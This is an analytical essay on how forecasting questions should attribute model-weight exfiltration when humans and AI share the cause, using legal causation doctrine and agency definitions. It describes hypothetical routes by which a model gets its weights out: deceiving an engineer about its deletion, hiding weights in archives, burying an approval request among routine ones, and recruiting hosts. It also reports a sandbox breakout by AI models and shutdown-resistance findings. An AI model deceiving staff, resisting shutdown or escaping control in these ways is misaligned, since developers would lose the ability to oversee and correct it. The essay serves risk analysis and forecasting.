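# Model weight exfiltration with both human and AI causes, and how forecasting questions should classify it

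## How model weights leave a developer and why forecasting questions ask who moved them

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on developers of the most advanced models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

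Model weights are a set of files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can keep files on a few secured servers and limit who may read them, but it can't do the same with what its researchers know. Unlike know-how, though, the files are complete, so a thief needs only hardware and some fairly standard software to use them. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it has almost no hope of getting the stolen copy back. RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts at least one case, arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

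Exfiltration means moving weights or other data, without authorisation, out of the systems where their owner meant them to stay. It doesn't include a developer choosing to publish its weights. If the model itself causes the move, this is called self-exfiltration. Jan Leike gave an early account of it in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, an essay he wrote while working at OpenAI. Researchers had begun to measure whether language models could do dangerous things, such as help build a weapon or find security holes, and the best models of the day were still poor at them. Leike argued that the most important question for misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, was whether the model could "steal" its own weights and copy them to a server its owner doesn't control.

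Autonomous persistence means that a model, once outside its developer's control, keeps itself running without people directing it. Exfiltration can happen without it, because a thief may leave stolen weights on a disk for years and never start the model. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, reflects the difference by scoring replication and persistence on separate scales, each from 0 to 5. Leike also distinguished exfiltration from persistence, and expected persistence to be easier because far more people could keep a model running outside a lab than could get its weights out.

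Authors differ on whose control they mean by "outside control." Leike meant the developer's. His rule of thumb, quoted in a LessWrong post on the essay, was to ask whether the model is running on your servers, because if it is on someone else's, you can no longer count on being able to stop it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert advisers, defines a loss of control scenario more strictly, as one in which AI systems operate outside *anyone's* control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a gang steals a model and runs it on its own machines, and the model obeys the gang, that copy is outside control in Leike's sense but not in the report's.

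### What a forecasting question has to settle

A forecasting question is a claim about the future that people assign a probability to. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions, including any fine print, that determine whether the final answer is YES or NO. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies those conditions to what happened.

A simple example is *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, which opened on the public forecasting website Metaculus in May 2022. Fifty-seven people forecast whether the weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, would become public through "a leak or hack" by the start of 2023. The community prediction was 1%, and the question resolved No. Because no leak had occurred, the resolver did not have to determine who or what was responsible.

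Other questions do depend on the cause. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* makes the thief's identity part of the condition. Another Metaculus question covers weights "stolen or leaked" from a frontier lab before 2030, a phrase that fits a human thief better than an escaping model (Leike put "steal" in quotation marks). In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test sandbox and attacked another AI company (Schneier, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). As of early September, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI weights had also got out.

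### Two clean cases

In the simplest human case, an employee with access to the weights falls out with management, copies the files and posts them on a public site. Strangers download them and run the model. No AI system helps come up with the leak or carry it out.

At the other end, a model gains access to its own weights, copies them to a rented machine elsewhere and keeps running there, paying the rent with money it earns. Nobody asked it to do this or helped it. The cloud company that rented out the machine didn't know what would run on it and made no decision about the model.

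Forecasters need to distinguish an employee's leak from a model's escape because different evidence bears on each. The chance of a leak depends on how many staff can reach the weights, how well the company vets them, and what an angry or bribed person can carry out of the building. The chance of an escape depends on whether a model is both able and inclined to act against its developer, and Leike noted that a model able to leave wouldn't necessarily choose to. A confirmed unaided escape would therefore be evidence of the model's ability and inclination, which an employee's leak would not provide.

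The track records also differ. Irreversible leaks have already happened. For models copying and sustaining themselves, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Only two of the studies covered it, and their findings conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and the researchers warn against reading it as a low probability. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so by late 2026 it is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

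Combining human theft and self-exfiltration in one forecast hides changes in the smaller risk. For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that people steal a given developer's weights over some period, and an independent 2% chance that a model exfiltrates its own weights, the risk that worries alignment researchers. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.80 × 0.98), or 21.6%. If the chance of self-exfiltration doubles to 4%, the combined figure rises to only 23.2%, a change that most readers of a forecast would dismiss as noise.

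Assuming independence is a simplification. Leike pointed out that an escape could become easier as more employees get direct access to the weights, because the model would have more people to try to influence. A developer that cuts its access list therefore probably lowers both probabilities. He also noted that good security has a drawback, since any model that gets past it will be more capable and likely to do more harm once outside.

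### Where the line blurs

Leike's use of "self-exfiltration" covers more than a model acting alone. He listed at least three ways a model could get out: persuading an employee to take the weights, tricking an employee into taking them, or exploiting security flaws in the infrastructure that runs the model. The first two involve a human. He also allowed that the cause could be either misalignment or misuse, where someone inside or outside the lab instructs the model to exfiltrate itself. A question writer who asks whether a model will "self-exfiltrate" in Leike's sense therefore includes several cases with both human and AI causes, perhaps without noticing.

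Neighbouring fields draw the boundary differently. Uuk and colleagues consider only loss of control that no human intended, which excludes cases of misuse. California's law lists weight exfiltration and loss of control as separate critical safety incidents, and each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. One event could fit both categories, which is harmless for a reporting duty because the developer must report it either way. But the overlap is a problem for a pair of forecasting questions meant to separate human theft from AI escape.

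It helps to break an exfiltration into steps.

1. Forming the aim. A goal takes shape that an outside copy would serve. An employee wants revenge, say, or a model pursues something that a shutdown would end.
2. Deciding to act. People nurse grudges for years without stealing anything, and a model could likewise have the aim and never act on it.
3. Gaining access. The employee may have it already as part of the job, while an outsider or an AI agent has to obtain it.
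4. Copying. A second set of the weights comes into existence, possibly still inside the company.
5. Transferring. The copy leaves the systems where the owner meant it to stay. At this point the exfiltration is complete.
6. Hosting. A machine somewhere else loads the weights and runs the model. A person can offer that machine, or the model can rent it.
7. Keeping it running. Somebody or something pays for the hardware, fixes faults and finds a new home when the old one closes. Autonomous persistence is a claim about this step.

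Here, a model's "aim" is a result that its behaviour consistently steers towards, and its "decision" is a course of action it took when others were open to it. Neither term implies anything about whether the model has an inner life.

People may steal model weights for different reasons. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief would make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and scale to match OpenAI's prices. The exception would be a model the public couldn't already get, at a price nobody else could beat. The rationale for the forecasting question on Russia assumes a different purpose, which is that a country short of chips could avoid the cost of training and use its computing power to run as many copies as possible. A model's own aim might be much more modest. Leike imagined an escaped model settling into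 an economic niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that covers its cloud bills. He added that bad actors might then steal it again, which would put a copy that the model itself had exfiltrated into human hands.

Either a person or an AI can carry out each of the seven steps. If exactly one of them carries out each step, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and 126 of them involve both. Many of these are implausible, but real events will also have steps that a person and an AI share, which adds more patterns. Classifying all of these mixed patterns as either human or AI requires treating some steps as decisive and ignoring the rest.

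### Three cases in between

In the persuaded-insider case, an AI persuades, deceives or pressures someone with access into copying the weights. For example, an engineer works with a model every day inside the company. Over some weeks, the model convinces her that management is about to delete it, which is false, and that deleting it would be a serious wrong. She copies the weights, takes them home and runs the model on her own hardware.

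In the human-started case, people launch the operation and AI agents carry out most or all of the exfiltration. The safety report's glossary defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. For example, a criminal group might tell its agents to steal whatever is valuable from an AI developer. The agents break in overnight, choose the weights and move them to the group's servers, and the group learns what they took the next morning.

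In the volunteer-host case, people run or shelter an escaped model that they did not help escape. Suppose a model gets out unaided and runs short of money, and a few strangers who find it online think it deserves to survive. They pay for machines and restart it when it crashes, while it continues to choose its own tasks. Hosts need not know that the model has escaped. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, imagines a model that gets out by passing itself off as an ordinary free download. People would then run it because it was useful for coding.

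The table sets these three examples beside the clean cases.

| Step | Employee leak | Unaided escape | Persuaded insider | Human-started | Volunteer host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the aim | Person | AI | AI | Person | AI |
| Deciding to act | Person | AI | Both | Both | AI |
| Gaining access | Person | AI | Person | AI | AI |
| Copying | Person | AI | Person | AI | AI |
| Transferring | Person | AI | Person | AI | AI |
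| Hosting | Person | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| Keeping it running | Person | AI | Person | Person | Both |

Some of these entries are debatable. The engineer shares her model's aim by the time she acts, so "AI" in the first row refers only to where the aim came from. The cases can also overlap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* suggested that escaped AIs might look for human defectors, or try to sell themselves to China. A model that made such an offer before leaving would be recruiting its insider and its host at the same time.

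There are four rules for classifying such events, and they differ mainly in the steps they depend on. The last-choice rule attributes the event to whoever made the last free and informed choice needed for the copy, so the engineer's case depends on how much the lie about deletion mattered. The aim rule attributes the event to whoever's goal the copying served, so the top row of the table is decisive. The control rule uses the bottom of the table and counts the event as autonomous if the model goes on without depending on human direction, regardless of who released it. The separate-record rule counts every loss of weights and records the human and AI roles as separate facts, without giving the event a single label.

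## Classifying by who made the last free and informed choice

Under the last-choice rule, an exfiltration counts as human-caused if a person knowingly made the final decision that let the weights leave. The resolver starts from the moment the copy left the developer's systems and works backwards.

1. Find the last decision without which the weights would have stayed where they were.
2. If a person made it freely, knowing what it meant, the event is human, however much an AI did beforehand.
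3. If someone or something forced or tricked that person, attribute the decision to whoever did so, which could be another person or an AI.
4. If an AI made the decision, look for an earlier human instruction that covered taking the weights. If there is one, apply the same test to the person who gave it. If there isn't, the event is the AI's.

The case for the rule is that a person who knows what she is doing can refuse. As long as the weights can't leave without her agreement, the developer has a human check, and a loss means that the check failed. Loyal staff are no protection if the weights can leave without anyone's informed agreement. The rule also means that the resolver doesn't have to work out how much each influence contributed when, for example, an employee leaks a model after being angered by a manager's insult, impressed by a newspaper article and encouraged by a chatbot.

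Some mixed cases are easy to classify under this rule. If a model gets out unaided and volunteers then host it, the event still counts as an AI escape, because the volunteers' choices weren't needed for the exfiltration. If a criminal group orders its agents to take the weights, the order is the last informed choice and the event counts as human-caused. An order to steal "whatever is valuable" is harder to classify, because the group may never have thought about weights.

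### Intervening acts and innocent agents

The rule comes from the law of causation, where courts often have to decide who is responsible when one person creates the conditions for a harm and another acts. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote in *Causation in the Law* that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, as long as the two aren't acting together. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued that urging someone to do something, and telling them that it will pay and that it is their duty, may make them much more likely to do it but doesn't cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle of water to boil.

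The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. According to the case summary on e-lawresources, a legal reference site, Kennedy filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to a fellow hostel resident, who injected himself and died. Kennedy's manslaughter conviction survived two appeals before the Lords overturned it. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself, they answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Lord Bingham allowed exceptions, including for children, vulnerable people, duress, deception and mistake.

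The doctrine of innocent agency covers many cases of deception. Suppose a man gives a nurse poison and tells her it is medicine, and she gives it to a patient. The law treats her as his innocent agent and attributes the killing to him, because she didn't know the dose was poison, even though she meant to give it.

The same distinction applies when an AI is the first actor and an insider is the second. If the AI argues the insider into copying the weights, the event is human, because she has made the kind of choice Williams described. If it tells her that the files are routine test logs, she has been deceived like the nurse, and the event is the AI's. The analogy works even if an AI cannot be guilty of a crime. How easily AI systems can talk people into such things is a separate, empirical question.

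### How much the insider has to know

English courts have recently spent years considering what makes a choice informed. Benjamin Field faked a loving relationship with Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, to inherit from him. Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of strong whisky and a sedative. Prosecutors alleged that Field had killed him by giving him one or both, or by smothering him. The trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder.

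The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objected that people don't usually think of drinking companions as emergency help, and that Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), a new panel of the Court of Appeal took a similar view. The swimmer relied on a false promise of rescue, so the swim was more dangerous than he thought, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to look after him. The panel quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

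The prosecution then appealed to the UK Supreme Court, whose case page for *R v Field* (2026) listed whether to reconsider *Kennedy (No 2)* among the issues. On 2 December 2026 the justices agreed with Field on the jury directions and left the retrial in place, as reported in LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*. Lord Leggatt said that whether a choice to drink is informed doesn't depend on what the person supplying the drink intends.

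The Court of Appeal said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar would have made no choice about taking it. His choice to drink the whisky wouldn't have been fully informed either, because the hidden sedative would have made the whisky much more dangerous.

These distinctions carry over to model weights fairly well. An insider who knows that she is sending the weights to an outside machine, but doesn't know the model's purpose, is like Farquhar with the whisky, so the event is human. If the model has hidden the weights in an archive that she thinks contains something else, she is like someone who has swallowed a secret sedative. She is like the swimmer if she copies the weights because the model promises that the copy will stay locked and unusable, when it has already arranged for someone to unlock it. In the last two cases she didn't know what she was agreeing to,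 so the event is the AI's.

The case is harder to classify when the engineer believes the model's lie that management is about to delete it. She knows what the files are and where they are going, but her reason for moving them is false. The *Field* ruling was about a hidden intention and doesn't settle this, and Lord Bingham's exception for deception doesn't specify what the lie has to be about. A narrow rule would count only lies about the copying itself, so the event would be classified as human. A broad rule would count any lie without which she would have refused, so the event would probably be classified as the AI's.

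The wide version requires the resolver to guess what she would have done if she had known the truth. It would also cover much ordinary persuasion, which often includes some exaggeration. The narrow version fits the reasoning behind the rule better, since she knew that the weights were leaving and could have said no. But it allows a model to get out by deception and still have the event recorded as human-caused, as long as the lie is about something other than whether the weights are leaving.

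### The Clawdbot market

At least one forecasting question has already used something like this rule. Clawdbot, later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw, is a personal AI assistant created by the engineer Peter Steinberger that runs on its users' own hardware. As it spread in early 2026, Manifold users could bet on whether a bot would exfiltrate "from its human to another host" without help by the end of February, in the question *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated without help*.

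The criteria are much broader than that title, which suggests a bot copying itself to a new machine. They require only that a bot sent data to an outside machine when no person was directly telling it to or approving the transfer "at the time of exfiltration". Any data counts, so a bot that sent one password to a stranger's server would qualify even if it never copied itself. Neither the title nor the criteria mention model weights. The criteria also allow a human to have set the bot up, and they accept a proof-of-concept demonstration, so the market could resolve YES without a real victim.

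Much of the argument was about "skills", which are add-ons of ready-made instructions that users download for their bots. Several commenters described themselves as AI agents. One betting on YES wrote that an add-on called "What Would Elon Do?" had been sending users' keys to a private server. It argued that this met the criteria because the user had installed the add-on but hadn't intended or directed the theft. Another asked how anyone would tell autonomous exfiltration from a person using an agent as a tool. The price was around 50% at some points and 67% at others. One trader thought that published security research already met the criteria and that the main risk was how the market's creator would interpret those criteria.

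The Elon add-on is weaker evidence than that commenter suggested. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes an add-on of that name as an experiment by security researcher O'Reilly, which showed users a pop-up saying they had been hacked "harmlessly". The pop-up doesn't demonstrate that any data was taken.

If an add-on really did steal keys, though, the last-choice rule would classify it as a human theft. The add-on's author published it in order to steal, and was the last person to choose knowing what would happen. The user didn't know, and the bot followed instructions that the author had planted. The market's wording points to YES instead, because its title is about help from the bot's own human and its criteria are about instructions at the moment of transfer. A question about model weights with the same wording could count an ordinary theft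 as an AI escape if the thief had planted instructions in a developer's tools.

### Old permissions, careless clicks and split knowledge

People often give an AI agent permission long before it acts. Suppose an engineer lets an agent copy project files to an outside storage service whenever it thinks a backup would be useful. Three weeks later, it copies the weights there. Manifold's phrase "at the time" would disregard her permission, which seems too strict, since a thief who schedules a transfer and then goes on holiday isn't giving instructions at the time either. (The market's criteria also exclude "intentional data transfers", which may cover the thief, but they don't specify whose intention matters.)

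Defenders of the last-choice rule can reply that an old permission still counts as an informed choice if the engineer understood that it covered the weights and an outside destination. If she was thinking only of documents and code, the agent, not a person, decided to send the weights out. A question writer could therefore require that a human instruction or approval specifically covered moving the weights outside, whenever the person gave it.

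Careless approvals are harder to classify. An agent might ask for permission dozens of times a day, and an engineer might get used to clicking yes. In one request, the agent plainly states that it will send the weights to an outside server, and she approves it without reading it. Her choice was free, but whether it was informed depends on whether "informed" means that she knew what she was approving or that she would have known if she had read the request.

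The second standard is easier to apply, because a record of the request may survive while there is little evidence of the engineer's state of mind. But it would classify the event as human even though no person knew the weights were leaving. A model could exploit this by burying one important request among many routine ones. The law gives some support to the stricter standard. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that when a doctor negligently treats a wounded victim, courts often still hold the attacker responsible for the death, even though the doctor may be liable too. By analogy, the exfiltration would still be attributed to the agent even though the engineer did her job badly.

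Even the looser standard has to exclude approvals based on a false display, because an engineer who reads a falsified request in full still doesn't know what she is approving. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that an attacker who controls an agent can filter messages and change the agent's responses before the owner sees them.

Knowledge can also be split between people. Say one employee selects the weight files for what she thinks is an internal backup. A second opens an outside connection for what he thinks is public documentation. A third pays for the storage and knows nothing about either. Between them they have all the facts, but none of them has made an informed choice to let the weights out. Pooling their knowledge and saying "the company knew" would classify the event as human-caused, even though no individual had any reason to refuse.

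Innocent agency offers a better answer, which is to attribute the event to whoever arranged the split. The event is human-caused if a human gave each employee a harmless-looking task, and AI-caused if an AI did. If nobody arranged anything and three ordinary mistakes combined to expose the weights, there is no culprit under the last-choice rule, so a question that uses it needs a separate provision for accidents. Proving who knew what may be difficult, and better wording can't remove that difficulty.

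### Whether a voluntary act can have two causes

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a voluntary act can also be someone else's doing. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that he compared influencing a person to pulling a trigger. If a slight nudge is enough, the explanation for the act lies mostly in the person who performs it. But if it takes enormous pressure to get someone to do what they would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act is partly the doing of whoever applied the pressure.

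The article applies this to *Wallace*, where a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept. The attack left him in constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His request was carefully considered and informed, but the article argues that his death was at least as much her doing as his. The jury wasn't persuaded that she had caused his death, and convicted her of a lesser offence.

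Feinberg's point matters for forecasting because insiders differ in how much pressure they need. One engineer may be about to leak the weights anyway when a model encourages him. Another may have protected them for years and give in only after the model has spent weeks persuading her. If both know what they are copying, the last-choice rule classifies both events as human. But the second is strong evidence that the model was able and inclined to get its weights out, which is what people forecasting an AI escape want to know. Williams accepted that human behaviour can be studied as the effect of outside influences and said that his doctrine was about responsibility, whereas forecasters usually care more about explanation.

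Defenders can reply that a YES/NO question needs a cut-off, but Feinberg's test is a matter of degree, and two careful resolvers could easily disagree about how much pressure is too much. A free and informed choice is at least an idea that people already use. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers drew on experimental psychology and found good support for the importance that Hart and Honoré gave to choice. Lipton notes in *Causation Outside Law* that Hart and Honoré also thought jurors could apply their ordinary notion of causation. A forecasting platform's resolver is in a similar position.

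*Field* shows the risk of relying too much on this test. A trial judge and two panels of the Court of Appeal disagreed about whether one man's choice to drink whisky was informed, and the Supreme Court had to settle it. The dispute produced a principle that a question writer can put in the fine print. For an insider's choice to count as informed, she has to know what she is copying and where it is going, but not what the AI wants it for.

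## Classifying by whose aim the copying served

Under the aim rule, an exfiltration is human-caused if the copying served a person's goal and AI-caused if it served an AI's. It doesn't matter who typed the commands or had the last chance to refuse. For the engineer who copies the weights because a model lied to her about its deletion, the classification under the last-choice rule depends on which lies count. Under the aim rule, the event is AI-caused, because the model was trying to get a copy of the weights outside and she made one only because of what it told her.

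A resolver could apply the rule like this.

1. List the people and AI systems whose actions the copy needed.
2. For each one, ask what goal those actions served.
3. If the goal came from someone or something else, through an order, a program or a lie, move on to the source.
4. Attribute the event to whoever or whatever the goal started with.

The best argument for the rule comes from ordinary theft. Suppose a thief writes a program that breaks into a company's network overnight, finds the customer list and sends it to him. We would still call it his theft. That wouldn't change if the program could plan its own route and recover from its own mistakes, because he would still get the list he wanted. A con man who talks a clerk into handing over a parcel uses the clerk much as the thief uses the program, and the law treats the deceived nurse similarly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and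 colleagues, 2022) remarks that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. So a person and an AI can each serve as the other's tool.

The rule also fits what people fear from misaligned AI. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents by subject. It has a separate category for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, which mentions manipulation and self-proliferation, and it puts malicious use by people elsewhere. Its category for dangerous capabilities notes that the harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or a failure. Knowing that a model was able to get its weights out is therefore not enough to tell which of these happened.

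The difference affects what a developer does next. If a gang's agents took the weights, arresting the gang removes the motive. If a model was pursuing its own aim, every other running copy probably has the same tendency, and will still have it after the developer fires the engineer the model deceived.

### How to find an aim without finding a mind

Kenton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The idea draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and requires no claim about consciousness. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water but won't adapt if the pipe gets wider, whereas a firm that sets prices to maximise profit will change them if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

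In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the opposite way the other 25%. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose the experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left once it has learned about the change. If it kept choosing right, the cheese would be a poor explanation of its behaviour.

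Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, approach the matter from the other side. They guarantee the outcome and ask whether the agent would still bother to act. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Roughly, he intended an outcome if

value of acting ≤ value of not acting, with that outcome guaranteed.

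Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 30 and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gains him 70. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would gain him 100 and he wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would gain him 0 and he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would happen.

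Applying the tests to a model that has copied its weights to an outside machine means asking whether it would still have made the copy if it had known that the machine could never run it, and whether it would have done so if another copy were already running outside. If the answer to both is no, that is good evidence that the model was aiming to have a copy running outside.

The tests also pick out accidents. Suppose an agent backs up a whole project to outside storage, and the weights happen to be in one of the folders. It would have made the same backup if the weights had already been outside, so their loss is like Alice's car. No one's aim was served, and a question using the aim rule has to specify what happens then. (Some legal definitions of intent do include side effects that were almost certain. Ward and colleagues leave them out.)

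Training can produce an aim that nobody wanted, so a trained model's aims are not always its developer's. Kenton and colleagues themselves give some support to the objection that they are. They say that a thermostat gets its goal-directedness from its designers, and they take a similar view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. But Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Its designers were responsible for the training, but running past coins served no goal of theirs. Similarly, when a model takes out weights that its developer wants kept in, it serves no goal of the developer's.

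### When copying is only a means

Suppose a user asks a model to run an analysis that takes a week. On the third day the model learns that its server will go down that night, so it copies its weights to a rented machine and finishes the analysis there. It does nothing to keep itself running after that. If the analysis had already been complete, the model would not have copied its weights.

Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot that has to fetch coffee must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Their definition counts all of these steps as intended, because the robot would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. By this definition, the model in the example intended to copy its weights. It is less clear whether the copying served the model's aim or the user's.

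There is a good argument that the aim was the model's. The user asked for an analysis and would probably have refused an exfiltration. If a manager sets a sales target and an employee forges contracts to meet it, the forgery is the employee's doing. The fear of misaligned AI also doesn't depend on a model valuing survival for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues mention self-preservation and acquiring resources as goals that agents may converge on because they help with so many others. If these goals always belonged to whoever set the task, a model's escape from its developer would count as human-caused whenever the model had been given a task, which is nearly always the case.

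The argument for the user rests on the wording of the rule. The copying served the analysis, which was the user's goal, and without that goal the model had no reason to leave. When Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", it answered a question about breakfast by hinting at a long yellow fruit. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. Both the goal and the intermediate step came from a few typed sentences. On this view, the model that copied itself is a badly supervised tool, and a clearer instruction would have prevented it from leaving.

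The closest evidence on whether instructions explain a model's behaviour comes from shutdown experiments, where instructions clearly matter but don't explain everything. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several 2025 models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The clarity of the instructions affected how often this happened, but some models did it even when explicitly told not to. By contrast, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

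A workable compromise is to hold the task-setter responsible for any means they asked for or would have accepted. If the instructions forbade moving the weights, or the user would plainly have refused, the event is attributed to the AI. The same would apply to agents that break out of a sandbox to pass a test after being told to stay inside. If a gang tells its agents to steal whatever is valuable and they take model weights, the event is attributed to the gang, even if nobody in it had thought about weights, because the gang would have welcomed them. In this case the aim rule is easier to apply than the last-choice rule, which depends on what the gang had in mind when it gave the order.

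### The MIT causal taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause. Their causal taxonomy has three variables, and each risk gets exactly one value for each.

| Variable | Main values | "Other" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A decision or action by a human, or by an AI | Human-AI interaction, or an unclear cause |
| Intent | An expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intent not specified |
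| Timing | Before or after deployment | Both, or not specified |

The intent variable doesn't record *whose* goal it was. In the persuaded-insider case, the engineer and the model both acted in pursuit of a goal. "Other" is probably the best value for entity, since it includes human-AI interaction. But it also includes risks whose cause the original document left vague, so anyone who later searched for persuaded insiders would have to separate them from those risks. The researchers attributed 42% of the risks they coded to AI, 38% to humans and 21% to "Other". They acknowledge that the scheme simplifies cases in which humans and AI systems interact.

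"Other" is much rarer among real incidents. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, an automatic classification based on the taxonomy attributes 699 incidents to AI, 281 to humans and only 8 (under 1%) to "Other". Part of the difference may be due to wording. The database classifies incidents by their *main* cause, and its description of "Other" mentions ambiguity but not interaction. A classifier that must choose a main cause will tend to label a mixed case as human or AI.

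An incident labeled both "AI" and "intentional" did not necessarily serve an AI's aim. The database's own example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, and there the goal is the programmer's. At least 127 incidents have both labels, since the database lists 416 intentional incidents and attributes only 281 incidents to humans and 8 to "Other" (416 − 281 − 8 = 127).

Coders can agree and still miss whose aim the copying served. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents, and all eight language models tested did at least as well on the causal taxonomy as the experts' agreement with each other. A third of those ratings were about timing, which is rarely difficult to classify, since the database puts 958 of its 988 incidents after deployment. The update also reports that the share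 of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Forecasters should check how the classifier handled cases with both human and AI causes before using that trend as a base rate for weight theft.

### The Russian-actor question

A question writer can make the rule more concrete by naming a principal, the person or group on whose behalf others act. For example, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* covers thefts from large frontier developers and requires the attribution to name Russian actors explicitly.

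Under the fine print, insiders count if they act "on behalf of Russian interests (not purely personal gain)". This resembles the aim rule, but read literally it tests the insider's motive when it should test Russia's. Suppose Russian intelligence pays an employee to copy the weights, and the employee cares only about the money. The literal wording would exclude this theft because the employee acts purely for personal gain, but the aim rule would attribute it to Russia because the copying serves the agency's goal.

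For outsiders, the criteria depend on the thief's identity. A group of skilled Russian hackers counts even if a company in another country hired it to steal the weights. Using Russian tools isn't enough, and false flag operations don't count. Both exclusions agree with the aim rule, since a tool's origin is weak evidence of who wanted the weights. The criteria don't depend on how much of the work software did, so the question could resolve Yes for a theft that a Russian agency ordered and AI agents carried out.

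The question does not provide for an AI as the principal, so it could resolve Yes if a model recruited a Russian hacking group to exfiltrate it, even though the aim was the model's. A companion question about AI escapes would need its own clause, such as "attributed to an AI system pursuing a goal that no person gave it, or using means that its instructions ruled out".

To judge motive, the resolver can rely on an attribution from a government, from the victim or a major security firm with support from a major news outlet, or from a detailed journalistic investigation. A denial by the victim weighs heavily against Yes. In a question about AI aims, that provision would give a developer a lot of influence over a finding that its own model had acted against it. Metaculus avoids this problem in its question about the July 2026 breakout by asking only whether the agents took any OpenAI weights,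 not why.

### Shared aims

People often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Under their definition, she intends all three outcomes but not the newsletter she gets as a result of giving.

That works for one agent with several reasons, but an exfiltration can involve two agents, each with its own reason. For example, an angry engineer might want to embarrass her managers while a model works towards having a copy of itself outside the company, and neither could get the weights out alone. The Russian-actor question counts joint operations as Yes, and a question about AI escapes could do the same. But if there is a matching question about human theft, both questions would resolve Yes on the same event.

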